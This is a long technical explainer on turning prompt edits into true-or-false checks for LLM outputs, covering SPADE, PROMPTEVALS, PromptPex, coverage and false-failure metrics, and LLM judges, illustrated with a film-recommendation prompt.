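# Deriving true-or-false checks for LLM outputs from prompt revision histories

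## Prompts, their revisions and true-or-false checks

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to a text prompt. Companies run the same prompt thousands of times over different data, for example to summarise every document in an archive or draft an email to every sales lead. Nobody reads all of the results, so developers write small functions that inspect each output and return true if it is acceptable in some respect and false if it is not. It is hard to know which functions a particular prompt needs. Since late 2023 researchers have tried to work this out from the successive versions of the prompt, which developers produce anyway. A developer who notices a bad output tends to add an instruction against it, and over time these instructions become a record of what the developer wants.

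### A prompt that recommends films

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that derives checks from prompt edits. It describes a streaming platform that wants to tell each user why a certain film would suit them. The developer writes a *prompt template*, a fixed text with placeholders for the data of each run. This template contains the instruction "write a personalized note for why the user should watch this movie" and two placeholders, {personal_info} and {movie_info}. For every pair of user and film, software fills in the placeholders and sends the prompt to the LLM, which returns a note. The template, the data and the LLM together make up an *LLM pipeline*.

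The developer tries the template on a few users and reads the notes. One note gives the user's ethnicity as a reason to watch the film. The template doesn't forbid this, and the personal information may well include the user's ethnicity. So the developer adds a sentence telling the model not to "mention anything related to the user's race, ethnicity", or any other sensitive attribute. This edit creates a new *prompt version*. The ordered list of versions is the *prompt revision history*, and the film prompt's history has seven versions. The sentences the developer adds or deletes between one version and the next form a *prompt delta*.

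### Why the instruction is not enough

The new sentence should make the fault rarer but can't rule it out, because nothing in an LLM forces the output to follow the prompt. Shankar and colleagues observed that models break such instructions unpredictably, on some data items and not on others, and concluded that developers need checks on the outputs.

They were working with GPT-4, and models have since become much better at following instructions. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, note that the best models score close to perfect on IFEval, an older benchmark of simple requests with instructions that a program can verify. Their own, harder benchmark puts one to three format constraints into a conversation of four to ten user turns and counts the final response as a pass only if it meets every constraint. The strongest of fourteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks,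 and the average was 25.1%. The tasks were possible to pass, since Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model had met all of its constraints in at least one of up to eight attempts.

A film note is an easier case than that, with a single turn and about five instructions, and newer models may do better still. But prompts grow as developers patch them. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, and by 80 rules none produced a fully compliant response. *LIFT* (2026) reports better results for long documents in which each section has its own constraints. Constraints elsewhere in the document affected frontier models only mildly, but smaller models kept getting worse. This offers little reassurance about a one-paragraph note, because every instruction applies to the same few sentences.

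Rare failures also add up at high volume. If a model follows the ethnicity instruction 999 times in 1,000 and writes 20,000 notes a day, about 20 users a day would still receive a note that mentions their ethnicity. One pipeline that Shankar and colleagues studied, which suggests outfits, ran tens of thousands of times a day.

### Criteria, assertions and judges

A *criterion* is a requirement in ordinary language that an output either meets or does not. The film prompt contains several, including "the note has no more than 100 words" and "the note does not refer to the user's race, ethnicity or other sensitive attributes". An *assertion* is a function that implements a criterion. It takes an output and returns true if the output passes and false if it fails.

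For the word limit, ordinary code is enough:

```python
def within_100_words(note):
    return len(note.split()) <= 100
```

The criterion about sensitive attributes calls for something else. A list of forbidden words would fail a harmless note that praises a landmark of Korean cinema, and it would pass a note that opens with "for someone of your background". The developer can instead put the question to a language model:

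```python
def no_sensitive_attributes(note):
    question = ("Is the note free of any reference to the user's "
                "race, ethnicity or other sensitive attributes?")
    return ask_llm(note, question)
```

Here `ask_llm` sends the note and the question to a model and converts its yes-or-no answer into true or false. A model used this way is called an *LLM judge*. It does not have to be the model that wrote the note.

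Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-off between the two kinds of function. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject valid outputs that don't match the pattern the programmer expected. A judge can handle nuance and free-form text, but it costs more, can change its verdict from one run to the next, and needs calibration against human graders. Xu and colleagues found that using a different judge to score identical responses moved a model's score by 5 to 9 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) add that the judge's question is itself a prompt, so small changes in its wording can alter the verdict. This concern motivated EvalGen, their tool for building assertions with a person's help.

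In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of grading schemes for LLMs, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) use "atomic rubrics" to mean sets of criteria for whether an output does something, rather than how well it does it. Anthropic writes of "graders" that contain assertions. The terms differ, but the idea and the main requirement for a criterion are the same. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. The word limit in the film prompt easily meets that standard, but the wording in an earlier version, "The note should be concise", does not.

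### Coverage and false failures

To evaluate a set of assertions, a developer needs *labelled outputs*, which are outputs that a person has marked good or bad as a whole. An output passes the set only if it passes every assertion in it.

Shankar and colleagues, in the SPADE paper, measure a set in two ways. *Coverage* is the share of bad outputs that the set fails. The *false failure rate* (FFR) is the share of good outputs that the set fails. Write yᵢ = 1 if the person marked output i good and 0 if bad, and ŷᵢ = 1 if output i passes every assertion and 0 if it fails at least one. With # for "the number of", the definitions are:

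```
coverage = #(ŷᵢ = 0 and yᵢ = 0) / #(yᵢ = 0)

FFR      = #(ŷᵢ = 0 and yᵢ = 1) / #(yᵢ = 1)
```

Higher coverage and a lower FFR are better. Suppose the developer of the film pipeline labels ten notes, four bad and six good, and runs the two assertions above on all of them.

| Note | Label | Fault | Word limit | Sensitive attributes | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | cites the user's ethnicity | true | false | fail |
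| 2 | bad | 140 words long | false | true | fail |
| 3 | bad | 130 words long, cites ethnicity | false | false | fail |
| 4 | bad | mentions a film the user never watched | true | true | pass |
| 5 | good | none | true | false | fail |
| 6–10 | good | none | true | true | pass |

The set fails three of the four bad notes, so its coverage is 3/4 = 0.75. It also fails one of the six good notes, so its FFR is 1/6, or about 0.17. On note 5, the judge mistook a remark about the film's Korean director for a remark about the user. Each assertion alone has a coverage of 0.5, but together they reach 0.75 rather than 1 because both fail note 3.

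Adding an assertion to a set can never lower the set's coverage or its FFR. For example, a function that always returns false has perfect coverage but also fails every good output. The two figures are therefore only meaningful together.

An FFR of 0.17 is also a bigger problem when bad notes are rare, and they are probably much rarer among live users than in a sample a developer assembled to study faults. If 20 notes in 2,000 are bad and the rates from the table hold, the set catches 15 of them but wrongly fails 330 good ones, so a developer who has to review every failure would soon stop doing it.

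Both figures are estimates, because developers compute them on a labelled sample rather than on every output the pipeline could produce. If the sample contains four bad notes, catching one more or one fewer changes coverage by 0.25. A fault that is absent from the sample does not affect the coverage figure, however common it later turns out to be.

### Why developers struggle to name the checks

Note 4 passed the checks because no assertion covered films that the user had never watched. Shankar and colleagues list thinking of such assertions first among the difficulties that developers face, since it requires predicting all the ways a model can go wrong. Writing the functions also takes time, many people who build pipelines have little programming experience, and a large set of uninformative assertions produces an overwhelming number of results. One of the nine practitioners who tried EvalGen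 said, "I get writer's block when thinking about what assertions to write".

Interviews from the first half of 2025 suggest that lack of time or skill does not fully explain the difficulty. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on LLMs. Thirteen had trouble establishing what to measure and what counts as good. One said of the time before release, "I don't know what good looks like". Twelve began with what they called vibe checks, trying the system and judging its outputs by feel. Some went on to develop explicit criteria, including a developer of an educational platform who kept a list of "quality markers" by noting what had prompted each like or dislike. Van der Maden and colleagues defend the informal checks as a necessary adaptation to the way LLMs behave. The example partly supports them, because that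 developer could state the criteria only after reading outputs.

Nineteen interviews can't show how common the problem is across the industry, but they are consistent with Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to look for those failures in bug trackers and support queues. Developers can also find them in a prompt's revision history. The film developer may never have listed the criteria for a good note, but wrote a sentence about ethnicity the day a note got it wrong.

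The earlier tools did not use that record. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) added two constructs, Assert and Suggest, to DSPy, a framework for writing programs out of calls to language models. The developer supplies a true-or-false condition, for example that a search query has at most 100 characters, and a message to use when it fails. On a failure, the program runs the model again with the faulty output and the message in the prompt. If the output still fails after the last retry, Assert halts the program, while Suggest logs the failure and continues. The DSPy documentation now marks Assertions as deprecated, and its *Output Refinement* page lists two replacements, BestOfN and Refine. Both call the model several times and keep an output that scores well enough. The developer still has to write the scoring function, either in code or with a judge.

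Guardrails provides ready-made checks, but developers still have to choose among them. Guardrails AI's *What is Guardrails?* describes a Python framework that combines these checks, called validators, into guards around a model's inputs and outputs. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* lists 65 validators. The film developer would find a length check there, a list of banned words, and a Bias Check that covers ethnicity. The Bias Check is related to the criterion but doesn't test it, since a note can mention a user's ethnicity without any bias. A general validator called LLM Critic would test the criterion if the developer typed it in.

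### From prompt edits to a working set

Deriving the assertions from the prompt's history takes five steps, though in practice they can overlap. In EvalGen, for instance, people grade outputs while the software is still writing functions.

1. **Find criteria.** A person or a model reads the changes between prompt versions and states the requirement behind each one. The sentence about ethnicity becomes "the note does not refer to the user's race, ethnicity or other sensitive attributes".
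2. **Write functions.** A model or a programmer turns each criterion into one or more assertions, in code or with an LLM judge.
3. **Choose a set.** The candidates usually include some that are wrong and some that catch nothing new because another assertion subsumes them. The aim is a small set with high coverage and a low FFR.
4. **Test the set against grades.** The developer compares its verdicts with a person's labels, preferably on outputs that played no part in choosing it.
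5. **Revise it.** Developers edit prompts and switch models, and people change their criteria as they grade more outputs, an effect known as criteria drift. Any of these can send the developer back to the list of criteria.

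## Finding criteria in the changes between prompt versions

SPADE first generates a large pool of candidate assertions from a prompt's revision history, then selects a small set from the pool. The criteria come from the first stage, which processes the history one prompt delta at a time.

### From two versions to a list of criteria

Shankar and colleagues compute each delta with difflib, a Python module for comparing texts, and tag every changed sentence as an addition or a deletion. An edited sentence counts as both. The fourth version of the film prompt, for example, differs from the third in one sentence:

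```
deleted:  Ensure the recommendation note is concise.
added:    Ensure the recommendation note is concise, not exceeding 100 words.
```

The first version also has a delta, because SPADE compares it with an empty text and counts the whole template as an addition.

SPADE then sends the changed sentences to GPT-4, along with seven kinds of requirement to look for and a catch-all "other". SPADE phrases each kind as a question, such as "Are there keywords that every LLM response should include?" GPT-4 classifies the changes and proposes criteria in the same reply. For each criterion, it returns a plain-language sentence, a class, and the words in the delta that the criterion came from. The request is for "as many assertion concepts as you can think of", provided they are specific and reasonable.

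A separate request turns the criteria into Python functions. Shankar and colleagues split the work because, when they asked GPT-4 in January 2024 to write functions directly from the deltas, it left out several that clearly matched a class. They thought newer models might already manage it in one step.

### The film prompt's seven versions

The film prompt's history gives at least one criterion per version.

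| Version | Deleted | Added | Class | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | the whole first template | inclusion | the note is personal and relevant to the user's information |
| 2 | – | use elements of the film's genre, cast and themes that fit the user's interests | inclusion | the note connects those elements to the user's interests |
| 3 | – | keep the note concise | qualitative | the note is concise |
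| 4 | the sentence from version 3 | keep the note concise, with at most 100 words | quantity | the note has no more than 100 words |
| 5 | the sentence from version 2 | name the genre and any cast members shared with films the user has watched | inclusion | the note names the genre, and the shared cast members are correct |
| 6 | – | mention any awards or critical acclaim | inclusion | the note refers to awards or acclaim |
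| 7 | – | leave out race, ethnicity and other sensitive attributes | exclusion | the note does not refer to sensitive attributes |

In version 4 the developer added a 100-word limit but kept the word "concise", so the history yields two separate criteria. A 95-word note that makes the same point twice is within the limit but isn't concise. The edit also rules out some interpretations of version 3. Shankar and colleagues mention that a model asked to check for conciseness might write a function that allows only 25 words, but the developer can't have meant that if they went on to allow 100.

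Shankar and colleagues print GPT-4's reply for version 5, which contains one criterion about the genre and another that the response "should include shared cast members". The instruction had asked for "any shared cast members", but the criterion omits "any". Read literally, it fails every note about a film that has no actors in common with the user's viewing history. The criterion for version 6 has the same problem, since many films have won no awards. Anyone reviewing such criteria should check that they keep the conditions in the original instructions.

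### Nine classes of change

Shankar and colleagues developed their classes from 19 LLM pipelines that users had uploaded to the public prompt library of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building such pipelines. The tasks included translating Python into TypeScript, reviewing code and teaching statistics. Each pipeline had between 3 and 11 prompt versions, and six had only three. There were 108 versions in total, or 89 edits if the first versions don't count. Two of the researchers labelled the deltas and revised the categories four times.

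The result has two branches. Structural changes, which received about 35% of the labels, affect the prompt's layout or specify the output format. Content-based changes, which received about 65%, affect what the task is or what counts as a good response. There are nine named classes, plus "other". The examples below come from Shankar and colleagues, and the last column gives a criterion each could support.

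| Branch | Class | Example of an edit | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | response format | start with "You might like" | the note begins with those words |
| Structural | example demonstration | add a sample response for science-fiction fans | the note has the same layout as the sample |
| Structural | prompt clarification | "Discuss" becomes "Explain" | usually none |
| Content-based | workflow description | analyse the viewing history first | none, unless the step leaves a trace in the note |
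| Content-based | data integration | add a placeholder for the user's reviews | the note makes use of the reviews |
| Content-based | quantity | under 100 words | the note has fewer than 100 words |
| Content-based | inclusion | mention awards | the note mentions awards |
| Content-based | exclusion | avoid plot spoilers | the note does not give away the plot |
| Content-based | qualitative | a friendly, positive tone | the note is friendly and positive |

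The classes differ a lot in how directly they lead to a check. A quantity instruction is almost a criterion already. A workflow description tells the model how to do the task, and the output may look the same whether or not the model followed it. Prompt clarification and data integration aren't among the kinds of requirement that SPADE prompts GPT-4 to look for, so any criteria from those edits have to be assigned to another category.

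In October 2023 Shankar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could assign the classes. Its F1 score was 0.81 against their own labels for all the deltas from the 19 pipelines. F1 combines precision (the share of assigned classes that are right) with recall (the share of right classes that the model assigns), and a perfect score is 1. Models have probably become better at this kind of work since then. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), Paixão, Tavares and colleagues had GLM 5.3 Flash sort the built-in instructions of coding agents, sentence by sentence, into twelve classes. It agreed with human coders on 93.4% of the sentences. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the texts, classes and measures are different. A correct class also doesn't guarantee a correct criterion. GPT-4 correctly classified the instruction about shared cast members as an inclusion but still left the word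 "any" out of the criterion.

### Is the final prompt enough?

Shankar and colleagues give several reasons for reading every change between prompt versions instead of only the final prompt. Developers often remove instructions to save money but still expect the same behaviour, they write, citing a 2023 study by Parnin and colleagues. Prompts are also ambiguous and imply more than one way to evaluate an output. Finally, a model that sees only one version of a complex prompt may miss some of its requirements.

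In the film example, the history adds very little, because six of the seven rows in the table correspond to text that is still in the final template. The exception is version 2, whose sentence the developer deleted in version 5. But the researchers made up this short prompt as an illustration, so we can't conclude much about long prompts from it.

The argument about complex prompts is plausible, but it supports giving the model less text at a time, which doesn't require a history. Software could split the final prompt into sentences and ask the model about each one separately. Shankar and colleagues say that a model asked directly for assertions misses parts of the prompt, but they don't report how much it misses or compare criteria from a full history with criteria from the final version.

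A drawback of working from deltas is that the model can't detect when a new instruction contradicts an old one elsewhere in the prompt, because SPADE's request for criteria contains only the changed sentences.

No later study appears to have made the missing comparison. The closest is *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), which is about conversations with chatbots rather than prompt templates. It found that a user's last message alone omits parts of the request established earlier in the conversation. It also outlines an experiment that would vary how much of the conversation the model receives while keeping the last message and the model fixed. The experiment was not run, so the effect on the answers is unknown. A similar test for assertions would extract criteria from the full history, from the final prompt as a whole, and from the final prompt sentence by sentence. Developers would then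 say which criteria they actually hold outputs to.

### What a deletion means

Deleted instructions are the strongest reason to keep a prompt's history, because the final prompt doesn't contain them. They are also the hardest part of the history to interpret. When the film developer deleted the sentence about genre, cast and themes, they may have stopped caring about themes. They may also have found that the model brought up themes anyway and cut the sentence to make the prompt cheaper to run. The most likely explanation here seems to be that they saw the new sentence, about genre and shared cast members, as a more precise version of the old one.

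If the old criterion stays on the list, a note that names the genre and a shared actor but no theme will fail, even though it follows the current prompt. Without it, no assertion will catch notes that ignore the user's interests.

Real prompt histories contain different kinds of deletions. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes one from rsyslog, a logging program. The developer deleted an instruction for coding agents and explained in the commit message (the note saved with a change) that the "Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh", so the requirement to call that script is clearly obsolete.

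Paixão and colleagues found a case in which a new rule replaced an old one. Many releases of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, told the model not to add any comments to code "unless asked". Much later releases told it to "match [the surrounding code's] comment density". A method that collects criteria from every change between versions would include both rules. In a heavily commented file, code that satisfies one would probably violate the other.

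Developers may also delete instructions to save money. Paixão and colleagues' coding scheme for changes to agents' instructions includes saving tokens or money as a motive. However, the scheme doesn't record whether developers still expected the behaviour after the change, and SPADE's argument depends on that.

The written record usually doesn't explain why an instruction changed. Paixão and colleagues traced changes in four open-source agents to 496 pull requests and individual commits, and only 48% of these explained why the instructions themselves had changed. Reasons are even scarcer in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions in such files across 1,867 repositories and found a recorded reason for only 0.9% of them. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% did so in rewrites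 that removed at least three quarters of a file, and the maintainer probably didn't consider each sentence separately in those rewrites.

Chakrabarti also tested the effect of such rewrites on 680 pairs of tasks and instructions from real repositories. The rewrites cut the files from 111 instructions to 27 on average, and compliance fell from 42.1% with the old files to 37.5% with the new ones. The maintainers had apparently removed some instructions that the work still needed, though the drop is small for such a large cut. The other deleted requirements may still apply, because the model may have met them without an instruction. The test was small, and instruction files for coding agents differ from pipeline prompts.

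The timing of a deletion may help show whether the developer still wants what the instruction described. Chakrabarti found that maintainers become less likely to delete an instruction as it gets older, and that they delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. The proposed explanation is that people delete an instruction only while they remember why it is there. If that is right, a sentence that its author removed two versions later was probably a failed experiment, while one that vanished in a rewrite a year later is more likely to express something the developer still wants.

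Asking the developer would be better than guessing, but may not always work. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) notes that developers struggle to recall what they tried in earlier versions. Chakrabarti suggests recording the reason at the time, in a comment that maintainers can read but the model never receives. One comment from the experiments records that a response used the word "wilderness" twice instead of the required five times. Chakrabarti tested these comments as a way to keep prompts short, but one like this would also give a developer the criterion and a failing example.

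Labelled outputs can help remove obsolete criteria, because SPADE's selection stage can reject a criterion that fails many outputs the developer marked good. They are less useful for finding requirements that the developer deleted from the prompt but still cares about. Shankar and colleagues labelled the outputs themselves for eight of the nine pipelines in their evaluation, judging whether each output met the prompt's instructions. Labels like these can't reveal a requirement that is no longer in the prompt, so the evaluation doesn't test the argument about cost.

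An instruction can also remain in the final prompt after it no longer applies. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a line that tells an agent to use `print()` for progress messages. The line reflects how the code looked when somebody wrote the instruction, but it still reads as a command after the code has changed.

### What real histories contain

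Nineteen pipelines are a small sample for general claims about how people edit prompts. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) covers a much larger sample of 1,262 edited prompts from 243 Python projects on GitHub. It includes only projects with at least 50 stars, 10 contributors and six months of development, and only prompts of at least 15 words. Some edits contained several changes, so there were 1,463 changes in total.

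| Kind of change | Share of changes | New criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| addition of a component, such as an instruction or example | 30.1% | often |
| modification of a component's meaning | 25.5% | often |
| rephrasing with the same meaning | 17.4% | no |
| removal of a component | 8.8% | unclear |
| formatting | 7.9% | rarely |
| correction of spelling or grammar | 4.9% | no |
| replacement of text with a placeholder | 2.3% | rarely |
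| reordering | 2.0% | no |
| uncategorised | 1.1% | unclear |

The first two rows include some changes that don't concern the output, such as extra background information. Tafreshipour and colleagues also recorded which component of the prompt each addition, modification or removal affected. Of these 942 changes, 60.4% concerned what they call considerations, meaning instructions or constraints on how the model performs the task. Another 11.9% concerned the format or style of the output. These two components are the most likely to contain a checkable requirement, and their additions and modifications come to about 600 changes, or 41% of the total. The true share of checkable changes could be lower, because some considerations are too vague to check, or somewhat higher, because a new example can also imply a format.

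A typical prompt history contains many edits that suggest criteria, mixed with many that add none. Rephrasing is a particular problem for SPADE because a reworded sentence shows up as a deletion and an addition. The model may then propose the same criterion again in slightly different words, creating duplicates that the selection stage has to remove.

Removals of considerations, the kind of deletion that matters most for SPADE's argument, make up only about 5% of all the changes. The pattern is different in the coding agents that Paixão and colleagues studied, where successive releases added 3,108 segments of instruction text, removed 2,751 and modified only 537. Part of the difference arises because their method counts a heavily reworded sentence as a removal and an addition. Even so, how useful it is to read deletions evidently depends on how a team edits.

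The data also suggest that developers often edit prompts for reasons other than bad outputs. Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to classify commits that changed prompts, and it labelled 59.7% as feature development and only 18.9% as bug fixing. These figures are rough, since the best reported accuracy for this type of method is 51%. Paixão and colleagues found something similar with a better-validated method. Of the 444 pull requests and commits that gave any reason, 34% mentioned the model's behaviour, 29% a new capability and 23% maintenance. An instruction added with a new feature can still provide a good criterion, but it isn't evidence that the model has ever got that point wrong.

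Commit messages are little help in telling these cases apart. Of 931 messages, 204 mentioned the change to the prompt, and 142 of those were as general as "Update prompts". That leaves 62, about one in fifteen of all messages, with specific information.

Some edits also introduced contradictions. A language model flagged 205 possible cases, and Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 of them. In one, a developer changed the chunk size in a code-generation instruction from 400 lines to 150, but left a later line that requested "the next 400 lines". SPADE would use only the edited sentence and propose a limit of 150. The developer probably wanted that limit, but outputs that followed the later line would fail the check. In another case, a prompt contained both a request for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and the instruction "Keep it short!" If both became assertions, hardly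 any chapter could pass them.

The researchers also tried to check whether edits had worked, but only 7 of the 101 projects with documented prompt changes had test cases or example inputs they could run. The responses changed as intended in four projects, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate a success rate.

### The public release

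In November 2023, Shankar and colleagues released an early version of SPADE's first stage as a web application. Users could paste in a prompt template or link to one in LangChain's library, together with its saved versions. People ran it more than 2,000 times on their own templates. The SPADE paper also refers to 2,000 pipelines, but that figure counts runs, and one pipeline can be run several times.

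A run of the early version produced 3.3 assertions on average, with a range of 1 to 10. The version in the paper uses different requests to GPT-4 and generates more assertions, often over 50 from just a few deltas. Inclusion and exclusion instructions were the most common sources of criteria. Shankar and colleagues also noticed that some developers wanted to hide part of the model's work from the user, a kind of exclusion they hadn't seen in the 19 pipelines. In one prompt, the developer told the model to query a database and then not to mention the database in its answer.

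Users clicked the download button in 48 runs, at most 2.4% of the total. They could also copy the code from the screen, which the application didn't count, so the number who kept the assertions is unknown. Nobody clicked the "thumbs down" button, but this is weak evidence of quality because people who find a free tool useless often leave without rating it.

Most of the runs involved a single prompt version, so the only delta was the entire prompt. In that case, SPADE asks a model to find all the requirements in one text, which its design was meant to avoid. The release therefore shows that people were interested in automatic assertions, but it provides almost no evidence about the value of a revision history.

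Some users may not have submitted their earlier versions, or may never have saved any. Shankar and colleagues note that the histories in LangChain's library contain only the versions that developers chose to save there, and that a developer may go through tens or hundreds of versions. Teams that keep their prompts in version control are more likely to have the earlier ones. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports 5,655 commits to instruction files for Claude Code alone. A developer who has overwritten the same text file since the first draft has only the current prompt.

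## Finding criteria in a single prompt, and what the prompt leaves out

Even without earlier versions, a model can read the current prompt and list the criteria that outputs should meet. These lists include most of the requirements stated in the prompt, but they match experts' criteria much less closely.

### Reference criteria for 2,087 prompts

Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) built *PROMPTEVALS*, a large collection of prompts with matching criteria. They took a snapshot of LangChain's public prompt library in May 2024 and kept 2,087 templates that describe a task and contain placeholders for data. They left out templates with only a "helpful assistant" instruction and the user's message, because these contain nothing to check an output against.

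GPT-4o then wrote the criteria in three passes:

1. **Generate.** GPT-4o received the template and a list of six kinds of constraint, which came from an earlier study of 51 developers. The kinds were structured output, multiple choice, length, content, style and the prevention of hallucination (made-up content). It proposed criteria of these kinds.
2. **Add.** GPT-4o reread the template and added any explicit requirements it had missed.
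3. **Prune.** GPT-4o removed criteria that were incorrect, redundant, irrelevant or hard to validate.

The result was 12,623 criteria, or about six per template. The researchers added the second pass after finding that the first had missed an average of 1.35 criteria per template. In a sample of 20 templates, they also wanted to remove 1.1 criteria per list. After all three passes, they checked the lists for 200 templates and made fewer than 0.02 additions and 0.2 removals per list. These figures may slightly understate the errors, since it is easier to accept a finished list than to notice what is missing from it. The reviewers also hadn't written the templates, so they could compare the criteria only with the templates' text.

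One template asks for a summary of a financial table in a professional tone, with no more than five highlights. Vir and colleagues use it to explain what they consider good and bad criteria:

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| the response lists no more than five highlights | good | the prompt states it, and it is easy to measure |
| the response does not repeat a highlight in different words | good | the prompt implies it |
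| the highlights are specific and not too broad | bad | vague and hard to measure |
| the response has no grammar or spelling mistakes | bad | not specific to this task |

The last verdict is debatable, because a developer who sends these summaries to clients would presumably reject one full of spelling mistakes. Leaving out such criteria keeps the lists short but misses expectations that people rarely write down.

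### Semantic F1

Vir and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on this task using 60% of the templates. They tested the models on 419 other templates by comparing each generated list with the reference list. To compare criteria by meaning, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is close to 1 for criteria with nearly the same meaning and lower for unrelated ones. This way, "the response should be concise" can match "the output should be brief", which exact matching would miss.

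Let r₁ to r_R be the R reference criteria and g₁ to g_G the G generated ones. Then:

```
recall      = (1/R) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, gⱼ)
precision   = (1/G) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, gⱼ)
semantic F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Recall finds the most similar generated criterion for each reference criterion and averages these similarities. Precision does the same in the other direction. (The paper's text swaps the two set sizes, but its explanation in words matches the formulas above.)

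Suppose the reference list for the film prompt has two criteria and a model generates three, with these similarities:

| Reference criterion | "at most 100 words" | "the note is polite" | "the grammar is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no more than 100 words | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| no reference to sensitive attributes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Recall is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70, precision is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.60, and semantic F1 is about 0.65. Nothing in the generated list mentions ethnicity, but the criterion about politeness still scores 0.5 as a match for it because the formula uses the best match, however poor.

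Real lists benefit from this too. One template asks the model to draft a paper sentence by sentence, with three numbered options each time. For this template, the untuned Mistral model produced generic criteria such as coherence, politeness and spelling, and still scored 0.34. A list can therefore score in that range even if it has almost nothing to do with the prompt.

| Model | Mean semantic F1 | Criteria per template |
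|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o, single step | 0.68 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B, untuned | 0.41 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 0.36 | 28.2 |

The scores don't show that the small models find better criteria than GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists itself, in three passes, and the small models trained on more than a thousand lists of the same kind. They could learn the usual wording and length of such a list, which raises the score whether or not the criteria are useful. The untuned models also lost points for malformed lists and for answers that broke off mid-sentence. The scores do show that a small model can imitate the slower procedure. The fine-tuned models took about three seconds per template, against nearly nine for a single GPT-4o pass, so a developer could regenerate the criteria after every edit.

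Vir and colleagues acknowledge that criteria written by an LLM may not capture what developers intended, and that it would be better to develop them with each prompt's author. Criteria with similar wording can also catch different failures. "At most 100 words" and "at most 150 words" would probably have very similar embeddings, but a 140-word note fails only the first. The benchmark compares lists of criteria without running them on any outputs, so it can't measure coverage or false failures.

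### Generating test inputs as well as rules

Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, describe a tool that generates inputs for a prompt along with rules for its outputs. Their main example is a prompt that takes a sentence and one of its words and returns a tag for the word's part of speech, such as NN for a noun. The tool works in five steps, with GPT-5 doing the first four in the current version:

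1. **Describe valid inputs.** For the example, an input is a natural-language sentence with a single word from it.
2. **Extract output rules.** Each rule has to be checkable from the output alone. One is that the output contains only the tag, without any additional text.
3. **Invert the rules.** The opposite of that rule is that the output contains the tag together with its full name.
4. **Write test inputs.** GPT-5 writes valid inputs for each rule and each inverted rule. The inverted rules steer it towards inputs that might make a model break the original rule, such as a sentence with the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb.
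5. **Run the tests.** The developer's chosen models process the inputs, and an LLM judge decides whether each output complies with the prompt.

Developers can edit the input description and the rules before the tool writes any tests. This lets them add requirements they know about but left out of the prompt.

Sharma and colleagues tried the tool on 22 prompts and four open models. For every model, its tests led to more non-compliant outputs than tests GPT-5 wrote without the extracted rules. Inputs from the inverted rules produced the most failures. The researchers count more failures as a better result because each one points to a weakness in the prompt or the model.

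A judge found that 89% of the rules had a basis in the prompt. Most of the exceptions came from a prompt for sorting news articles into categories. It doesn't specify whether an article can belong to several categories or whether the model may add an explanation, so GPT-5 filled these gaps with its own rules. Such rules are risky to use as assertions, but it is useful to ask the developer about them.

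To test whether the extracted rules were complete, Sharma and colleagues replaced each prompt with a task description and those rules, then compared how often the two versions produced non-compliant outputs. The agreement was 96.8%, but this figure is a cosine similarity, which ignores scale, so it would have been 100% even if the rewritten prompts had produced non-compliant outputs exactly twice as often throughout.

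The tool checks compliance rather than correctness. Its judge doesn't receive the input, so it can confirm that an output is a permitted tag but not that it is the right tag for the word. In the film pipeline, a judge like this could enforce the word limit but couldn't catch a note that mentions a film the user never watched, because that check requires the user's viewing history.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

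Even perfect extraction recovers only what a prompt contains or implies. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) investigated what happens to requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. GPT-4o proposed candidates based on developers' published prompts, a brainstorm of possible failures and mistakes in models' outputs. The researchers kept candidates that at least one of three people considered important. For each requirement, they prepared a Python checker or an LLM judge. On a sample, the LLM judges' verdicts matched human verdicts 95.6% of the time.

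Each prompt in the main experiment stated only 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers rotated the selection so they could test every requirement both with and without an instruction. They ran the prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

Leaving out an instruction lowered the success rate by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their outputs. They did this most often for requirements about format (70.7%) and least often for conditional ones (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather when it matters for a trip. For requirements taken from developers' own prompts, they did so in 65.2% of cases. Many instructions in real prompts may therefore make little difference to the model's output.

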